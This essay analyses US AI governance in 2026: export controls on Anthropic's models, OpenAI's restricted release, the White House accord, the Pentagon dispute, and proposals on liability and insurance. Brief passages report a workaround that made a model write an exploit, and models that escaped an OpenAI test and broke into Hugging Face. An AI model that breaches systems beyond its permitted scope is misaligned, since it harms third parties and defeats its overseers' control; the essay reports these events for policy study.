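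Anthropic's delay is more informative because no incident forced it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both judgments can be right, since a delay can set one company back substantially while making little difference to an industry that carries on without it.

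The argument that antitrust law is the main obstacle to a larger slowdown rests on what lawyers would probably advise, and Felstead cites no specific agreement that lawyers blocked. There is more direct evidence that competition is the main obstacle. In 2023 an open letter asked all developers to stop large training runs for six months. No developer did so, and Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it blamed its rivals, not antitrust law. Later that year it said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify.

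Antitrust law probably becomes the obstacle only once developers are ready to accept inspections and penalties, and by early December 2026 they had not publicly shown that they were. They could find out how much the law would restrict a specific agreement by describing it to the Justice Department and asking for a business review letter.

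## Safety promises to government when its powers are unclear

A developer that promises safety measures to the US government is bargaining with a party that can also give it orders, though it is unclear which orders are lawful. No federal statute gives an agency general power to approve AI models before release. Yet in 2026 federal officials got Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI to postpone the full release of another, and Anthropic made promises about its future models. The officials relied partly on requests and partly on older export laws, and no court had settled how far those laws apply to AI.

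### A voluntary order

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models had strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could ask whether a model met that threshold, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help officials choose those partners.

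The order also specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because the disclaimer covers only that section and a later clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. Another clause denies anyone an enforceable right under the order, so a developer could not sue to hold the government to the disclaimer.

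Some early critics thought the system was too weak. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) approved of its design but wanted it to be mandatory. Another article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and that courts would immediately block any attempt without plausible statutory backing, but the Commerce Department found a statute to use ten days after the order.

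### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

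Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a means of privately notifying a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, according to S&P Global.

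The Commerce Department claimed two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets an agency set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

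Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Inside the United States, export rules apply when someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national. Fable's users get answers to their prompts but never see the model's weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers, a practice called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules do not restrict giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program, even though an expert can sometimes work out its source code.

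Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was less sceptical and thought there was at least a plausible legal basis, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But he doubted that using a model remotely is an export. He pointed out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which legislators would have had little reason to do if the law already covered it.

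The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the technique produced only routine defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could check it.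 Commerce's letter gave no details of the danger.

Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

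*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had also agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. The dispute that led to these commitments concerned one flaw in one model. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

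### OpenAI's limited release

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied the next day, releasing the model to around 20 companies at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

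OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, but called the process the strongest path to a wider release. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, after OpenAI had waited 12 days without any order or statute requiring it to.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to release the text (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In November *The Information* reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

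### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

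The accord set no dates, but the White House later added some. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The signatories may have been considering what could replace the accord. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. A company that expects a binding rule has a reason to show that a voluntary one works. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that companies were taking responsibility.

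The accord could still matter in court. If six leading companies hire outside auditors, a developer without one will look careless to a jury.

### How an untested power produces consent

In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He asks which models the unpublished framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He had made the argument more fully in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that after the controls on Anthropic every request carried an implicit threat, so a developer could no longer treat the framework as voluntary. Commentators with quite different politics agreed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation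 for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, made the same diagnosis in June. *The Fable Fiasco*, from R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, called the directive the preclearance system that the order had disclaimed.

The threat can work even if the government would probably lose in court, because the developer loses money while it waits for a ruling. Suppose that the government will lift an order at once if the developer accepts conditions that cost it c. Let L be what the developer loses while a court decides whether to suspend the order, and p the chance that the court does so. If the developer sues and loses, it accepts the same conditions. Suing then costs L + (1 − p) × c on average, and accepting at once costs c, so the developer should sue only if

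p × c > L

If the withdrawn model earns $20 million a day, the most costly conditions that it would accept without suing are:

| Chance that the court suspends the order | Time to a ruling | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 days | $2 billion |
| 70% | 30 days | $857 million |
| 95% | 30 days | $632 million |
| 70% | 5 days | $143 million |

If the order were almost certainly unlawful, the government's leverage would fall by about a quarter, from $857 million to $632 million. A faster court ruling would reduce it by five-sixths. Courts are unlikely to act quickly or boldly here, because judges tend to defer to the government on national security and the export control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies.

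The government also has a reason to settle, because a defeat would show every other developer that it could not carry out its threat. Like Galanter's repeat players, it does better to make a deal and keep the legal question open. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, according to the Harvard essay, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left a judge with little to decide.

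Pressure explains only some of what developers agreed to. Anthropic had let the government test its models for nearly two years, and Amodei had argued days before the letter arrived that officials should have the power to block dangerous releases. Anthropic called some of its June commitments a continuation of earlier work. OpenAI had also shown GPT-5.6 to the government before officials asked for a limit. The threat probably had the most influence on promises that cost money immediately, such as OpenAI's 12-day wait and the classifier that blocked harmless requests.

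### The Pentagon and limits on use

In February the government had tried to remove a safety promise from Anthropic's contract terms, which barred the use of Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After the company refused to loosen the terms, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a category for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. R Street reports that no American company had received the label before. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, and assumes that OpenAI had taken note of that action.

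Lawyers disagreed about whether the label was legal. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes a March headline that it "Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System". The Pentagon had used two laws to apply it, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation separately. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic challenged the other, made under a federal procurement statute, directly in the appeals court in Washington (*Brief of Petitioner*, 2026), which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

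The split favours the government. A win against one designation does not remove the other, so Anthropic has to win both cases to clear its name. If it had an even chance in each case and the outcomes were independent, its chance of winning both would be one in four. The appeals court's decision also carries more weight as precedent than a trial court's, and its reasoning extends beyond Anthropic. Every developer that updates its own models can influence them, so the Pentagon could make the same argument against any supplier that insists on limits.

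The California ruling still helps Anthropic, which can cite it if officials act against the company again. Officials now know that a judge may strike down a designation if their statements tie it to what a company has said, so they will probably give technical reasons and keep political ones to themselves. That would make retaliation harder to prove. The split between the courts makes a settlement less likely, because each side can point to a court that agreed with it.

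On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, *The Next Web* reported. Full-court rehearings are rare, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Until a court overturns the ruling, other suppliers will negotiate assuming that they can lose government business if they limit military use.

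The government has a serious case. A military that relies on a model has reason to worry about a supplier that can change the model's behaviour, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how a country uses force. But officials could have addressed that concern by buying from another supplier. The designation went further, and it shows other developers what they risk by keeping such a limit.

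### Fast promises and weak guarantees

Governments do get results quickly when their powers are unclear. Anthropic built and tested a new safeguard in less than three weeks. The accord is meant to put outside auditors in place three months after the companies signed it, whereas California's legislators had cut audits from SB 53 and Congress was still debating its own bills.

It is harder to tell how much these steps improved safety. If Anthropic was right about the flaw, the new classifier removed little danger. Commerce lifted the controls after a fix aimed at one technique, which suggests that the flaw was narrow, though officials may have cared more about the promises. OpenAI's case offers clearer evidence. The government cleared GPT-5.6 on 8 July, and in the same month GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. Limiting the first customers could not have prevented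 that, because the models escaped from a test that OpenAI was running.

The promises also differ in who can see them and what happens if a company breaks one.

| Promise | Can the public read it? | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to Commerce, June | Partly, through press reports and Anthropic's own account | Commerce can reimpose the controls |
| Voluntary framework, August | No | Unknown |
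| White House accord, September | Yes, but it is one page | No stated penalty |

Secrecy weakens a safety promise. Outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept it, juries can't use it to judge what careful developers do, and rivals can't copy it. Outsiders also can't check whether the framework has the gaps that critics have found in other rules. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that a threshold based on computing power can miss models that become more capable through cheap further training.

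The promises are also easy to undo. Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the Commerce Department is willing to threaten the company, and policy can change with the president. The Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights under export control, and a year later it used export law to withdraw a model from the market.

The evidence on political use is mixed. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. But less than two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its model, which they would have had no reason to do if they only wanted to hurt Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of Trump, accepts that the controls may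 have been legitimate. It also warns that a president could secretly favour one party or company, but gives no example of this under the framework.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is hard to tell whether the June order came from concern about safety or from hostility to Anthropic. Without published criteria, other developers can't know whether a safer model or a better relationship with the White House would protect them from a similar order, so they have reason to spend money on both.

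## Whether clearer rules would do better

Legislators could remove much of this doubt by writing down what a developer must do and which harms it must pay for, but they have mostly done only the first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several state efforts moved towards transparency and away from liability after the fight over California's SB 1047. The new laws specify what developers must publish but not who pays when a model hurts someone. Proposals on liability range from safe harbours, which protect a company from lawsuits if it meets stated conditions, to rules that would make it pay however careful it had been.

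### Certification by private bodies

Ball, who objects to letting judges and juries write the first safety standards, would give the job to private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Joining one would be voluntary. A developer that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care than usual, and the body would check that it did. In return, people could not bring tort claims against the developer over what customers did with its models, though they could still sue under civil rights and consumer protection laws.

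The bodies would examine the whole company, including its research practices and the models that only its staff use. Ball thinks rules for individual models go out of date too quickly, because developers update them almost weekly. He adds that a private body could pass safety information between developers without the antitrust risk of direct sharing.

A developer will join Ball's scheme only if it fears the lawsuits it would otherwise face. If it expected claims over misuse to cost $200 million a year, it would accept certification costing up to that amount. If courts then ruled that developers owe nothing for strangers' crimes, the protection would be worthless and the developer would leave. The scheme therefore works only while developers outside it still face some liability for misuse, or at least some doubt about it.

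Ball wants several private bodies to compete on cost and technical standards, which gives a developer a reason to pick the least demanding one. His proposed safeguards against this depend partly on government oversight. But he favours private bodies because he doubts that government can keep up with AI, so officials might not notice when a certifier had become too lenient.

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, had a similar design. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The bill did not become law that year. In 2026 Connecticut's legislature passed a more modest plan, a voluntary pilot programme for organisations that assess AI systems, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

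A draft federal bill from June 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would protect the auditors instead. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that it would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year by state-licensed organisations, and would shield those organisations from liability. Auditors might otherwise refuse the work for fear of lawsuits over models they had passed. However, an auditor that nobody can sue has less reason to be thorough, so the quality of the audits would depend heavily on how strictly states policed the licences.

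In the simplest exchange, developers get legal protection for publishing information about their systems. According to VentureBeat, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 offered developers a safe harbour if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods. It kept the usual malpractice rules for doctors, lawyers and engineers, so a patient harmed by an AI system's bad advice could still have sued the doctor who relied on it.

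### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected developers from the largest claims. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a report on its tests.

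The bill did not require any particular level of safety. The protocol could be a high-level summary, with redactions, and had to include only "an illustrative summary" of what the company might do if a model crossed a danger threshold. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill did not make the protection depend on how the model performed in those evaluations.

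It would also have produced an odd result for developers that were careless but not reckless. Victims' families could have sued such a developer for negligence as usual if its model had helped someone kill 99 people with a chemical weapon, but not if it had helped kill 100.

Transformer reports that OpenAI testified for the bill and that the bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind does not normally matter under the law on highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability, called the bill "pretty indefensible"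 because it gave near-total protection in exchange for a weak requirement.

In May OpenAI told the state's senators that it did not support the safe harbour. It said it had testified for other parts of the bill and had been silent on this one. That is hard to reconcile with a company spokesperson's defence of the bill's approach in April. Protection from liability was the bill's main benefit to developers, so a company was unlikely to overlook it.

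The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists no floor vote and shows that the bill went back on 22 May to the committee that assigns bills. Legislators instead passed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported, and the governor signed it on 6 July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law goes further than those of California and New York by requiring an annual independent audit. According to Capitol News Illinois, only the attorney general can seek its penalties, which reach $3 million per violation, and a late amendment specified that the law gives private citizens no new way to sue. Illinois therefore did not enact the shield, but the new law did not settle who pays for a catastrophe.

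### Liability without fault

Strict liability would settle that question in the victim's favour, and developers would gain only predictability. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil also suggests that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a model causes $100 million of harm in an incident that had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster. The court would add $1 billion, the average cost of that risk, so the developer would pay for it while it still could. But nobody knows how to measure such a chance precisely, so Weil's rule would add doubt about the penalty while removing doubt about the standard of care. If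 one expert put the chance at one in 1,000 and another at one in 10,000, the extra damages would be $1 billion or $100 million.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, takes a narrower approach. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs's office describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so states could pass stronger laws. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the discussion draft that followed would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

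The liability rule would fill a gap. A company can sue a person who breaks into its computers, but if a model does so when nobody told it to, the company has to show that the developer was careless. Under the draft, a company in Hugging Face's position would probably have a claim without having to prove that. The word "unintended" would be difficult to apply, though. If a user tells a model to make money by any means and it steals from a bank account, the developer could argue that the user had accepted the risk of a crime, and the victim might have to work out who had intended what.

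*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for outsiders to sue when a developer's agents harm them. A model bill for states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the companies responsible. The bill lists factors for deciding whether a model is defective, including its control mechanisms and the testing before release. Developers would know what courts must consider, but the list does not settle how much testing is enough, just as the four factors of fair use have not settled whether training is lawful. The bill also would not treat a developer as the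 manufacturer if somebody else had "substantially altered" the model, which leaves room for dispute whenever a user removes the safeguards from an open model.

A Senate draft from September 2026 would have put a duty of care for AI companies into federal law and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). One national rule is easier to follow than several state ones, but a duty to take reasonable care would leave companies as uncertain as negligence law does.

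### Europe's two directives

The European Union has already extended strict liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and covers AI systems even when they run on the developer's own servers. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the maker was careless.

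The directive also makes proof easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume the product was defective. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules address the problem Weil described in American negligence cases, where nobody can trace the relevant steps inside a model.

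In return, the developer is not liable if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence depends on what science could have revealed rather than what the company knew, so a developer gains nothing by skipping a well-known test. This gives developers a better incentive to test than American law, under which a bad test result can count against the company that sought it.

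Some doubt remains even here, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts have yet to decide what that means for a chatbot. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological injury), property damage and lost data, so a company could not use the directive if a model broke into its systems.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a company's breach of duty had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Businesses that suffer a loss must therefore rely on each country's own law. As a result, liability is fairly clear when a chatbot injures its user but much less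 clear when a model attacks a company.

### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Even the clearest rule cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected cost is $10 billion. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so it bears an expected cost of $0.5 billion and other people bear the other $9.5 billion. Economists call a company that could not pay the full damages judgment-proof. The prospect of damages only partly deters such a company.

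A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $5 billion to society, but under strict liability it would save the developer only $250 million, so the developer would not buy it for $300 million. Under a negligence rule that clearly required the safeguard, the developer would buy it, because doing so would remove its whole $0.5 billion in expected liability. Shavell analysed this difference in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A clear standard of care can therefore do more than strict liability to deter a company that cannot pay for the harm, as long as meeting the standard costs less than the company stands to lose.

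Some developers are worth far more than $50 billion. Transformer reported in May that Anthropic had agreed to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. If a catastrophe wiped out that value, its owners would bear $9 billion of the $10 billion expected cost, so they would have nearly the right incentive. The victims would still collect far less than $900 billion, because most of that valuation rests on future profits that would disappear with the company. If the harm were $10 trillion, the owners would bear only 9 percent of it.

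### What insurance could correct

A company that had to insure itself against catastrophe would pay for part of the risk every year, whether or not the disaster happened. But insurance also gives companies less reason to prevent accidents, because they won't pay for them. Insurers can counter this effect, known as moral hazard, by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, requiring certain precautions and refusing claims from those who break the terms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

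He finds the most room for improvement in catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer, since the fear of losing sales does little to prevent those. In frontier AI he identifies several problems that they might reduce:

- Developers may be unable to pay for the worst accidents.
- They are racing for market share.
- They underinvest in safety research, because it is expensive and rivals also benefit from it.
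- Their founders may be overconfident.

An insurer could help with the last of these by setting its own price for the risk. It would also turn a vague standard of care into written conditions, and if a court later demanded more, the insurer would bear most of the difference.

Trout doubts that this would happen without legislation. Insurance policies usually exclude catastrophic risks, and insurers that compete for customers sometimes charge too little or make only superficial checks. He proposes a law that would require cover for catastrophic risks only and encourage one specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. The law would forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they would leave the risk with that company. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund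 the research.

Insurers could not correct everything, partly because they set prices from past losses and there are none for the disasters that matter most here. In an appendix, Trout looks for precedents in nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks, but in each of those fields insurers knew more about how the harm would happen than anyone knows about a model that escapes human control. A mutual insurer owned by a handful of developers could not pay $1 trillion either, and its main use would be to inspect them.

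### Sharing the bill

Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that if one developer causes more harm than it can pay for, the others cover the rest. American nuclear operators already have a limited version of this, in which they all contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers.

The table compares these rules using the same safeguard, which halves a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion in harm.

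| Rule | Most it would be worth paying for the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Developer bears all the harm | $5bn |
| Strict liability, developer worth $50bn | $0.25bn |
| Negligence, with a clear standard that requires the safeguard | $0.5bn |
| Strict liability plus $250bn of compulsory insurance | $1.5bn, if the insurer halves the premium |
| Liability shared by five developers worth $50bn each | $0.25bn to the developer, $1.25bn to all five together |

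Shared liability works by giving the developer's four rivals a reason to press for the safeguard, and they have the expertise to tell whether it is working. It does not make the developer itself more careful, since the developer still loses at most everything it has. Each rival would gain only $250 million from the safeguard and would prefer the others to do the inspecting. A careful company could also go bankrupt because of a careless one. And if the five agreed on common limits and inspected each other to enforce them, a statute would have to permit the agreement, because antitrust law discourages agreements of that sort.

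### Whether developers want clearer rules

Baker and Raskolnikov's theory predicts that a firm will prefer a clear rule to an unclear one, even if the clear rule is somewhat stricter. OpenAI's dealings with California seem to support this prediction. The company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. That August, its chief global affairs officer asked Governor Newsom to accept compliance with federal and international frameworks as compliance with state law (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). A year later, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter.

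In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These are specific duties, unlike most of SB 53, which lets each company write its own framework.

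But OpenAI may have had other reasons for its request. The conduct it wanted companies to monitor was almost exactly what its own models had done to Hugging Face a month earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggests the request could help show regulators and investors that the company takes safety seriously.

The request might also have hurt competitors. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed duties would push costs onto smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established ones. He added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar point in its 2025 letter, while arguing for fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams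 often cannot."

SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, which weakens Kimura's argument. Start-ups would be affected only if California lowered that threshold, but a large rival that had not yet built such safeguards would be affected immediately. OpenAI had already paid for them, so a legal requirement would add little to its costs and would stop competitors from saving money by going without them.

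OpenAI's position began to change before the break-in, so damage control cannot be the whole explanation either. In May it endorsed the independent audits in Illinois's SB 315, apparently the first time it had backed such audits in a state bill, according to Transformer. But the break-in helps explain what OpenAI asked for in August and why it asked then.

Anthropic has also been selective about which rules it supports. It supported SB 53 and an early version of SB 315 that would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. But in October 2026, *Politico* published a federal bill that the company had been circulating privately. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill and might have made it even harder for the government to stop a dangerous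 release. Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models four months earlier, so the company had an obvious interest in a law that defined the government's powers narrowly.

Both companies seem to want clearer rules, but their record does not show that they would accept much stricter ones to get them. A better test would be a rule that imposed a large new cost on a developer, such as compulsory insurance against catastrophe.

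Legislators may also be unable to make some rules clear yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's 2026 plan for federal regulation, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Until those methods exist, a developer and its auditor could disagree about whether the developer had met a requirement.
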